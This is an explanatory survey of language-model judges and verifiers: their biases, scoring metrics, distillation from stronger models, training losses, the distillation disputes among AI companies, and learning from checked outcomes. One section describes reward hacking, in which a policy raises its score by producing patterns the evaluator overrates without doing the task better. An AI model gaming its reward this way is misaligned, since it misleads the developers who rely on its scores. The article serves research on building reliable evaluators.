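# Language models as judges and verifiers: training them on a stronger model's verdicts or on feedback from the environment

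## What language model judges and verifiers do, and where their training labels come from

A language model evaluator is a model that assesses another model's output, such as a chatbot's reply, a solution to a math problem or a change to a program. Researchers distinguish judges, which score or compare outputs by stated criteria, often where no single right answer exists, from verifiers, which estimate whether an output is correct or whether an agent completed its task. The distinction is loose, and the same model can do both jobs. Developers use evaluators to score benchmarks, choose among candidate answers and supply the reward in training. These uses require many verdicts, so developers have a strong incentive to train a small, cheap model instead of calling a large one each time. The labels for training it can come from a stronger model's verdicts, or from the result of checking the answer,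 running the program or letting the agent attempt the task.

### From word overlap to model judges

Before language models could grade text, researchers relied on people and formulas to grade it. The best-known formulas, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text. They take very little compute and give the same score every time. But a good summary may share little of the reference's wording, and a request for a travel blog post has no reference. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) compared ROUGE with people's ratings of summaries and found rank correlations between 0.06 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. ROUGE did better where annotators had scored summaries by their similarity to a reference, which is roughly what ROUGE measures.

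Human rating remained the standard, but it is slow and expensive, and raters disagree. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that these problems are worst when evaluation has to run continuously during training or across a large public leaderboard.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made model judges respectable, and later work still uses its terms. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, covering eight categories such as writing, math and coding, with ten questions in each. Six models answered them. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes, and OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the same pairs. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

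Those figures leave out ties. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Leaving ties out removed 484 of 1,343 comparisons, over a third. It also hid some of the judge's inconsistency, because Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict that flipped with the order of the answers as a tie. Agreement also depended on which models were paired. It was about 70% when the two were close in strength and nearly 100% when one was far better, so a benchmark full of lopsided pairs will make almost any judge look good. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a later comparison across tasks in which model judges tracked human ratings better than the older formulas did, though the correlations were still low to moderate and varied a lot.

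### The common biases, then and now

Zheng and colleagues also named the biases that researchers have tested for ever since.

Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. To measure it, they generated two similar answers to each question and had the judge compare them in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both ways in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. The answers were so similar that people would sometimes struggle to choose between them too. To measure length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did 9% of the time. They also tested for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1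 25% higher, but they had too little data to draw a conclusion.

Strong models now show much less position bias than they used to. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judge saw the same prompt again. The excess was at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older models. Cheaper models can still be strongly biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how far the first-placed answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model of the kind a developer would pick as the starting point for a cheap evaluator. Qwen 3 8B also repeated its own verdicts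 almost perfectly from run to run, so a judge's consistency does not show that it is unbiased.

Recent results conflict on how an answer's length affects the verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions and found that Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the longer one, while Claude Sonnet 4 mildly preferred the shorter. Norman and colleagues also tested all three models. The expanded pairs are probably the better test, since ordinary pairs differ in quality as well as length. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges marked down a better answer when it was padded. So length still affects verdicts, but whether a judge favors longer or shorter answers now depends on the model.

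Self-preference has proved hard to measure. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers without names attached. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. The judges often voted for the replacement too. On average, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing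 style, and self-preference under blind conditions disappeared. Some self-preference is probably real and works through style and shared mistakes, but much of what researchers first called narcissism was ordinary error.

### What an evaluator returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluators by whether they judge one output, a pair or a whole list at a time. An evaluator that scores one output is easy to run at scale but can miss small differences. One that chooses between two outputs picks up finer distinctions but needs many more calls, since ten answers make 45 pairs. A judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when comparing them directly. Its pairwise choices can also conflict with each other, as when it prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C.

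When a question has a right answer, the natural output is correct or incorrect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, trained small verifiers that take a question, a reference answer and a response, and label the response correct, incorrect or invalid. Invalid responses are those that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. Simple text matching is not enough for this task because it fails on equivalent answers that are written differently, such as two forms of the same formula.

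Some evaluators return only a number, and others write a critique. A person can check a critique, and the model that produced the output can use it to make corrections, but writing one adds cost. Lukassen and colleagues compared ordinary judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. At the median, a 2026 judge cost 37 times as much per verdict and took six times as long, mostly because it wrote an explanation of 90 to 540 tokens (word fragments). The typed decision models were nearly as accurate on unaltered pairs but more easily swayed. All eight showed position bias, and several switched answers when falsely told that most people preferred the other one.

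Finally, an evaluator can score an answer by its result alone or score each step. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind outcome-level verifiers and the second process-level verifiers, usually known as process reward models. Step scores show where a solution went wrong and let a search abandon a bad line of reasoning early. However, training a process-level verifier requires data with a label on every step, which is much harder to get.

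### Three uses, with different costs of error

In benchmark scoring, the evaluator grades many outputs from several models, and only the averages matter. Averaging largely cancels out random mistakes, but it does not remove a systematic preference for one company's style.

Evaluator errors do more harm in best-of-N, where a model generates N answers to one question and the system keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. With 16 candidates, the evaluator has 16 chances to overrate a bad answer, and one such error is enough to make the system discard a good answer. An evaluator with good average accuracy may therefore improve best-of-N results very little if its errors are concentrated among the answers it scores highest.

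When an evaluator provides the reward in training, it scores the outputs of the model being trained, which researchers call the policy, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the evaluator overrates some pattern, the policy produces more of it, and the evaluator then has to score outputs unlike any it was trained on. Raising the score this way without doing the task better is usually called reward hacking.

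### Testing an evaluator

Researchers most commonly test an evaluator by collecting human verdicts on a set of outputs and counting how often the evaluator agrees with them. Where human verdicts are too expensive, many studies use the verdicts of a strong model, called a reference judge, as the standard. High agreement with a reference judge shows that the evaluator resembles that judge, but gives no independent evidence that either is right.

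*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, is the standard test for verifiers that work step by step. It contains 3,400 model-written solutions to math problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. The evaluator has to name the first wrong step or state that there is none. Only the first error counts, because it is unclear whether a later step is wrong if it follows correctly from a wrong number. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked each solution until three of them agreed, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% on which no three of five annotators agreed. A verifier that outputs scores needs a cutoff to pick out the first wrong step. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) counts the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error.

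The hardest part of ProcessBench also shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Of its 1,000 solutions to problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, 759 contain an error. If an evaluator only has to say whether a solution contains an error, one that always says yes is right 75.9% of the time. An evaluator that catches 70% of the faulty solutions and passes 70% of the sound ones is right only 70% of the time, but only this second evaluator can help someone choose between solutions.

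| Measure | Always answers "error" | Right on 70% of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 70.0% |
| Usual F1, for the label "error" | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.33 |
| Harmonic mean of the two accuracies | 0 | 0.70 |

The usual F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of solutions flagged as faulty that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty solutions that the evaluator flags). The constant evaluator can still score well on it, because it has perfect recall and decent precision on the more common label. ProcessBench defines F1 differently, as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the accuracy on faulty solutions, for which the evaluator must name the right step, and *b* is the accuracy on sound ones. This score is zero if either accuracy is zero, so the constant evaluator scores zero. To interpret an F1 score, a reader therefore needs to know which version it is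 and how common the label in question was.

Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for agreement. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label, then kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ). Norman and colleagues report that on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o matched the label 67% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.31, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched it 96% of the time, for a kappa of 0.88.

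On MT-Bench, they found that judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa near 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but most of it seems to come from how judges handle ties. With three equally likely outcomes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figure excludes ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. The 2023 study's agreement figure with ties, 66%, gives a kappa of 0.49 by the same formula.

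### How an evaluator learns

Developers train evaluators in two main ways, often one after the other. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects examples that each contain an answer to assess, the desired verdict and perhaps a written explanation. Training adjusts the model to make each word of the verdict and any explanation more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples, including any mistakes in them.

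In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For example, an evaluator might write out its reasoning and a verdict, then receive a score of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not, so the training data needs labels but no written reasoning.

A popular version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train an additional model to predict how much reward to expect, and count an output as good if its reward exceeds the prediction. GRPO drops that model and instead compares a group of outputs sampled for the same input. Each output's advantage, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts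 at a verdict is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the verdict from that group. GRPO can also train the policy that an evaluator scores, with the evaluator supplying the rewards.

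Reinforcement learning still requires labels, because a verdict can be rewarded only by comparing it with a label. The training method and the source of the labels are separate choices, but discussions of evaluators often confuse them.

### Where the labels come from

People are the oldest source of labels, but having them label hard material is expensive. The first three annotators agreed on the location of the error in less than half of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained in ProcessBench, even though they had a reference solution.

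A stronger model can provide the training labels instead of people. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. For an evaluator, those outputs are the teacher's verdicts and usually its reasoning. The first fine-tuned judge models were trained this way on outputs from GPT-4 and its predecessor. Liu and colleagues also mention xVerify, a set of small verifiers distilled from GPT-4o.

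Environment feedback is a result that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as whether an answer matches a known one, whether code passes its tests, or what state a website is in after an agent has used it. It is usually an outcome label, meaning one label for a whole attempt. Developers can also use it to label single steps by Monte Carlo estimation, which completes a solution many times from a given step and counts how often the final answer is correct.

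The model can also label its own data, for example by answering a question several times and treating the commonest answer as correct.

Real datasets mix these sources. For CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues gathered over 1.3 million responses, had three Qwen models vote on whether each matched the reference answer, and discarded the unanimous cases as too easy. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the remaining responses several times under different prompts, and the cases where its verdicts agreed became the training pool. People labeled the others, and most of the valuable cases among them went into the test set. The reference answers resemble environment feedback, but a model decided whether each response matched them, so many of the training labels are partly a model's opinion.

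### One bug fix, two labels

Suppose an online shop shows ten items per page and computes the number of pages as `total // 10`, which divides and drops the remainder. With 25 items, the shop shows only two pages and leaves out the last five items. A coding agent submits a patch that changes the formula to `total // 10 + 1`. This correctly gives three pages for 25 items, but it also gives three pages for 20 items, so some customers will now see an empty third page.

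To get a label by distillation, a developer gives the teacher the bug report and the patch and asks for a verdict. A good teacher may work through the case of 20 items, reject the patch and explain why, and the small evaluator can learn from the explanation as well as the verdict. The teacher can also object to things that tests rarely measure, such as a misleading variable name or a special case that exists only to satisfy a known test. But the teacher doesn't see the program run, so it can miss problems that the patch doesn't show. For example, the shop's search page, whose code is in another file, may use the same formula and already add one to the result, or the database may return `total` as text and crash the division. You et al. note more generally that a judge given only the supplied text can't read workspace files, database records or execution results. The teacher may also be wrong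 and still give an explanation that reads as well as a correct one.

To get a label from the environment, the developer applies the patch and runs the test suite. The run immediately exposes the crash and, if a test reaches that code, a search page count that is now one too high. A persuasive comment in the patch does not affect the result. But a suite that tests only 25 items passes the faulty patch, and the evaluator then trains on an example wrongly marked as correct. A test that requires one exact error message can also fail a sound fix that words it differently. And a bare pass or fail applies to the whole patch and does not identify the faulty line.

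A developer who notices the gap in the test suite can fix it by adding one test for 20 items. Fixing the teacher's gap requires letting the teacher open the other files and run the code before it decides, an arrangement You et al. call Agent-as-a-Judge. The teacher's verdict then also rests partly on feedback from the environment.

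## The case for distilling a stronger model

Distillation suits tasks where nobody can write a checker. The developer needs only a description of what makes an answer good and access to a model that can already judge such answers. The first fine-tuned judges appeared in 2023 and were trained with the same basic method, which later developers have kept and refined.

### The recipe

The developer starts by collecting instructions like those the judge will see in use. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took its instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) sampled 105,000 from four public collections. One instruction might be to write to a landlord about a broken heater.

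Several models then answer each instruction, which exposes the judge to many kinds of mistake. Wang and colleagues used five models of similar size, and Zhu and colleagues used eleven. One model's letter might say when the heater failed and ask for a repair, while another's might threaten legal action without mentioning the heater.

Next, the teacher scores the answers and explains its scores. GPT-4 might give the first letter 9 out of 10 and the second 3, adding that the landlord could not tell from the second letter what to fix. The developer can show the teacher a reference answer too. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every pair with and without one, and its scores changed for most pairs. They trained JudgeLM on both kinds of judgment. In a small trial, a judge trained only without references agreed with GPT-4 76% of the time, but 73% when it was given a reference. A judge trained with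 references reached 80%.

The fourth step is to remove bad verdicts. Wang and colleagues showed GPT-3.5, their teacher, each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the verdict changed, which left 300,000 examples. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, used a stricter filter for their judge, Auto-J. They kept only pairs on which GPT-4 agreed with an existing human verdict, so Auto-J's labels are partly human. On their test set GPT-4 matched people only 62% of the time, counting ties, so the filter probably removed a large share of the data.

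A second model can filter the training examples when no human verdicts exist. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a small detector of prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in documents to hijack the model that reads them. A larger model from a different family relabels every example without seeing the teacher's label, and training uses only the examples on which the two agree. This removes mistakes that only one of the models makes, but not those they share, and it probably reduces the number of hard cases, on which models disagree most.

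Developers can also reduce position bias at this stage. Zhu and colleagues added a copy of each pair with the answers and their scores swapped. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers changed places rose from 73% to 79%.

### The training loss

Finally, the developer fine-tunes the small model on the teacher's text. Let *x* be the prompt, which contains the instruction, the answers and any criteria, and let *y* be the teacher's output, which is *T* tokens long. The loss for one example is

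*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all *T* tokens and *P* is the small model's probability for the next token, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. The loss falls to zero only if the model gives every one of the teacher's tokens a probability of 1. Li and colleagues computed it over the output alone, so Auto-J got no credit for predicting the question or the answers.

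*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) uses the same loss to train small models to summarize court opinions. The formula stays the same whether the target is the teacher's final output, its reasoning, or both in sequence.

When a judge learns to produce both the teacher's reasons and its verdict, the verdict contributes very little to the average loss per token. Suppose the teacher wrote 99 tokens of reasons and one token of verdict, and the student gives that verdict a probability of 0.5. The loss on the verdict token is -ln 0.5, or about 0.69, which adds only about 0.007 to the average over 100 tokens. A student can therefore imitate the teacher's prose very well while its verdicts are little better than guesses, so the developer has to measure verdict accuracy separately.

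This procedure is looser than the original form of distillation. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original method trains the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Companies that sell access to a model through an API don't expose that distribution, so judge developers usually train on the teacher's text alone. A verdict then looks the same in the data whether the teacher was 51% or 99% sure of it.

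### Why the reasons matter

Training a judge on scores without the reasons for them would make both the data and the finished judge cheaper, but Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, found that it made the scores of a 7-billion-parameter judge less accurate. On a test set made in the same way as the training data, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.860 with the labels when it had learned to write GPT-4's feedback before the score, and 0.668 when it had learned the score alone. The difference was much smaller on Vicuna Bench, a separate set of 80 questions, where the correlations were 0.457 and 0.413.

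The teacher's reasons could help the student in two ways. They show which features of an answer the teacher considered, which a score alone does not. If they come before the verdict, the student can also use them as intermediate steps in reaching it. For example, after writing that a letter never mentions the heater, the student is more likely to give the letter a low score.

JudgeLM gives its scores before its reasons, so only the first of these can help it. Zhu and colleagues compared the two orders on a small version of the judge and found almost no difference in agreement with GPT-4, 75.9% with scores first and 75.5% with reasons first. Swapping the answers also changed the verdict about equally often in both orders. But the inconsistent verdicts favored the first answer over the second by 13 percentage points with scores first, compared with 4.5 with reasons first. They still chose scores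 first, because a user who doesn't need the reasons can stop the model early. Stopping early cut the time to judge 5,000 pairs on one GPU from 6 hours and 40 minutes to 24 minutes.

More recent evidence more clearly favors training on the teacher's reasoning. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compared judges that were fine-tuned and then given identical reinforcement learning with GRPO. Those fine-tuned on a teacher's reasoning ended up less biased than one fine-tuned on labels alone. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces, and the judge fine-tuned on labels alone behaved more like a plain classifier. Of the teachers tested, GPT-4o produced the least biased judge.

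### From PandaLM to Selene Mini

Wang and colleagues built PandaLM to choose training settings for other models. They used it to pick settings for five models, and human experts compared each model's answers to 170 instructions with those it gave when trained on the default settings. On average, the chosen settings won about 80 times and lost 25. As a judge, the 7-billion-parameter version of PandaLM matched human verdicts 59% of the time, against 63% for its teacher, GPT-3.5, and 66% for GPT-4.

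JudgeLM trained Vicuna, an open chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA, on GPT-4's verdicts. Before training, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions, so part of what it learned was the format. The size of the starting model mattered more than the amount of data. A judge with 33 billion parameters and 3,500 training examples agreed with GPT-4 85% of the time, while one with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 examples reached 84%.

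The largest JudgeLM, trained on all the data, agreed with GPT-4 about 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench, but that comparison favors JudgeLM because it was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, while the people weren't trained to imitate each other. JudgeLM's result on PandaLM's test set is better evidence. It agreed with the human labels there 75% of the time, nine percentage points more than GPT-4, though the GPT-4 figure comes from Wang and colleagues and may reflect a different prompt.

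Auto-J needed far less data, 3,436 comparisons and 960 assessments of single answers. Li and colleagues wrote 332 criteria for 58 kinds of task and gave GPT-4 the relevant ones for each judgment. They left the criteria out of Auto-J's own prompts because versions given the criteria tended to paraphrase them instead of judging the answers. Auto-J agreed with human judgments 55% of the time, compared with 43% for ChatGPT and 62% for GPT-4.

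Auto-J's criteria are fixed at training. Kim and colleagues wanted users to supply their own, so they trained Prometheus with a scoring rubric in every prompt. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five answers to each instruction, one meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, with matching feedback. The labels are therefore the scores GPT-4 was told to write for. When GPT-4 graded such answers without being shown the intended scores, its scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with them. Prometheus reached 0.86 on the same test. This doesn't make it a better judge than GPT-4, because the result shows, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, that Prometheus had learned how this dataset works.

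The Prometheus paper also reports a correlation of 0.897 between its judge's scores and those of human raters on 45 answers, against 0.882 for GPT-4. Forty-five answers are too few for that difference to be meaningful. On FLASK, a larger test with human scores, the same judge's correlation was later found to be only 0.449.

That later figure comes from Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, who set out to build one judge that could both score single answers and compare pairs. Since the original dataset had five scored answers to each instruction, they could form ten pairs from each set and take the winner from the existing scores. GPT-4 wrote the comparisons. They trained one copy of the model on each format and then merged the two copies' weights. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average,

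θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two copies and α sets the balance. The version that worked best also discards some of the changes that training made to each copy. The merged judges did better than judges that had trained on both formats at once. On FLASK the larger one reached a correlation of 0.555 with people, up from 0.420 for the same base model without this training, while GPT-4 reached 0.679.

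By 2025 some developers were using models to supply only the reasons for verdicts. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) used 577,000 labeled examples from 16 public datasets. For each example, a model wrote one critique arguing for the labeled verdict and another arguing for a wrong one. Each critique defends a verdict the model was given, so it doesn't record how anyone reached that verdict. The argument didn't match the verdict in 0.8% of the critiques for the labeled verdict and 23.7% of those for the wrong one.

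Having a right and a wrong version of each example allows a different loss, *L* = *L*_DPO + α*L*_NLL. The second term is the imitation loss above, applied only to the right version. The first comes from direct preference optimization, or DPO, and for a right output *c* and a wrong output *r* it is

*L*_DPO = −log σ(β[log(*P*(*c*)/*P*₀(*c*)) − log(*P*(*r*)/*P*₀(*r*))])

where *P*₀ is the model's probability before training, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model may depart from its starting point. This term falls when the right output gains probability relative to the wrong one. It can also fall while both become less likely, provided the wrong one drops faster, so the imitation term is there to push the right one up.

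Training raised the starting model's average score across three types of task from 0.660 to 0.756, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.743. Agreement with medical experts rose from 64% to 74%, and accuracy on a set of finance questions rose from 66% to 72%.

| Judge | Starting model | Source of labels | Training data | First reported result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (2023) | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | 300,000 pairs | 59% agreement with people (7B version) | GPT-4: 66% |
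| JudgeLM (2023) | Vicuna, 7B to 33B | GPT-4 | 100,000 pairs | 75% on PandaLM's test (33B version) | GPT-4: 66% |
| Auto-J (2023) | LLaMA-2-chat 13B | GPT-4, filtered by human verdicts | 4,396 judgments | 55% agreement with people | GPT-4: 62% |
| Prometheus (2023) | Llama-2-Chat, 7B and 13B | Scores GPT-4 aimed for | 100,000 answers | 0.897 correlation with people, on 45 answers | GPT-4: 0.882 |
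| Prometheus 2 (2024) | Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | As above, plus pairs | 300,000 examples | 0.555 correlation with people on FLASK | GPT-4: 0.679 |
| Selene Mini (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B | Public datasets | 577,000 examples | 0.756 average over three task types | GPT-4o-mini: 0.743 |

The results come from different tests, so each one can be compared only with the figure beside it. The developers reported these results themselves, and several of the judges have done worse in independent tests.

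Distillation remains common in 2026 and is now used for more kinds of judging. *SRR-Judge* (2026) calls it a central strategy for building compact judges, and describes a judge that rates each step a search agent takes rather than a finished piece of text.

### What its advocates claim

Distillation can train a judge on qualities that many users care about but no checker can measure. Kim and colleagues mention whether a reply is suitable for a child to read, or formal enough to send to one's boss. A developer can put such a standard in a rubric, and the teacher can apply it to thousands of answers the same day. This breadth is probably distillation's strongest advantage, although the student learns the teacher's idea of what is formal enough.

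A distilled judge can also explain its scores in writing. When crowdworkers compared written feedback, they preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. Their usual objection to GPT-4's feedback was that it was vague, and to Prometheus's that it was too harsh. People's preference for an explanation is weak evidence that the score is right, but specific feedback gives users something to check.

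Cost is easier to measure. Zhu and colleagues paid about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or 4 cents each, so judging 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 costs $200. The smallest JudgeLM judged 5,000 pairs, with reasons, in 50 minutes on eight GPUs, which costs about $13 if a GPU rents for $2 an hour. The savings would cover the $4,000 spent on data after roughly 107,000 verdicts, not counting the cost of training, which is modest for a small model (Selene Mini took 16 hours on eight GPUs). Someone who grades a benchmark twice a year will never need that many, but a developer who uses the judge as a reward could need more than that in one run, since 20,000 prompts with eight attempts each require 160,000 verdicts.

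Running the judge on one's own machines also keeps data private. Wang and colleagues gave this as a main reason for building PandaLM, and it matters most to organizations that can't send customer messages or medical notes to another company. The developer still has to send the training examples to the teacher, but can choose public or invented ones.

Finally, a downloaded judge doesn't change unless its owner changes it. A company can update or withdraw a commercial model at any time, and scores from before and after an update may not be comparable. In Kim and colleagues' results on Vicuna Bench, repeated scores from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.925 with each other, while the March version's scores had a correlation of 0.833 with June's. A researcher who scored one model before that update and another after it would have mixed the effect of the changed judge with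 any real difference between the models. A fixed judge avoids this, though it also keeps its faults while the models it grades improve.

### Whether the teacher's owner allows it

The leading companies' terms restrict training on their models' outputs. Zhu and colleagues write that OpenAI prohibits the development of competing models, so they released JudgeLM's data for academic research only. According to Interconnects, API providers' terms have prohibited distillation for competitive purposes for years. Academics and open-model developers worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023. The worry faded in 2024, and by February 2026 no provider had taken action against a small developer.

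It is unclear how such a rule applies to a judge. A small judge that a hospital uses to check its own summaries hardly competes with OpenAI, but a judge that provides the reward for training a general chatbot contributes to a competing product, even if none of the teacher's text enters the chatbot's training data.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of something close to this second case. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic said three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek. Some were grading tasks with a rubric, in which Claude acted as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked for "censorship-safe"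 alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thought were probably meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic gave no figure for the grading tasks alone. It said it had used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, but it didn't publish the records.

DeepSeek does not appear to have publicly answered Anthropic's accusation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported no reply from the company and noted that skeptical commentators pointed to Anthropic's own disputes over training data. The closest thing to an official response came months later, in a different case. After US accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that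 distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* describes this as the Chinese government's first direct response to the Kimi K3 accusations.

Lambert argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges barely amounted to a substantive experiment, probably came from a small team, and would have a negligible effect on the company's next model. He also thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had supplied rewards during a live training run, because the requests came through so many separate accounts. Even if every exchange had been a grading task, with eight attempts per prompt, they would have covered fewer than 19,000 prompts, which supports his view that the scale was small.

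But the same number of exchanges would be a lot of training data for a judge. It is one and a half times what JudgeLM used and over thirty times what Auto-J used. Even if only a tenth of the exchanges involved grading, that could be enough to train a useful small evaluator, though Anthropic did not say that DeepSeek trained one.

Lambert also expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then has to learn from its own outputs rather than another model's. That argument applies to the answers but not to their scores, which can still come from another company's model or from a judge distilled from it. Grading may therefore become one of the more valuable things to take from a strong model.

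Anthropic made a larger accusation in June 2026, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, defended distillation as a widely used technique (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

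A developer can avoid much of this problem with an open-weight teacher, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* describes a half-billion-parameter detector trained on labels that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model produced and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super checked. All three models ran on a single machine. With this setup, no API terms apply, the training examples stay private, and the teacher doesn't change unless the developer changes it. The developer can also read the teacher's token probabilities, which makes the original form of distillation possible.

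The teacher's license still applies, and it may restrict commercial use or set conditions on models trained on the outputs. Using an open-weight teacher can also shift the dispute to how the teacher itself was trained. Qwen's license may allow a developer to train a judge on Qwen's outputs, but Qwen comes from the lab that Anthropic accused in June.

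## The case for learning from checked outcomes

A teacher model may reject a correct solution because its method is unusual, and an evaluator trained on the teacher's verdicts will probably learn the same bias. Labeling solutions by checking their final answers avoids this. If the correct answer to a math problem is 36, a solution that ends in 36 gets a positive label whatever its method. The check works equally well on solutions too difficult for the teacher to follow.

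### The argument from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI agents should learn from grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action, rather than from human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether the action is good before anyone has seen what it leads to. For a fitness plan, a fall in the user's resting heart rate is a grounded signal, whereas an expert's approval after reading the plan is prejudgement. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by baking a cake from the agent's recipe and reporting whether it tasted good.

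In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton argue that training an agent on people's ratings of its actions, made without seeing the results, usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the raters undervalue. One of their main examples of learning from checked outcomes is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language so that software can check every step. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with the checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024.

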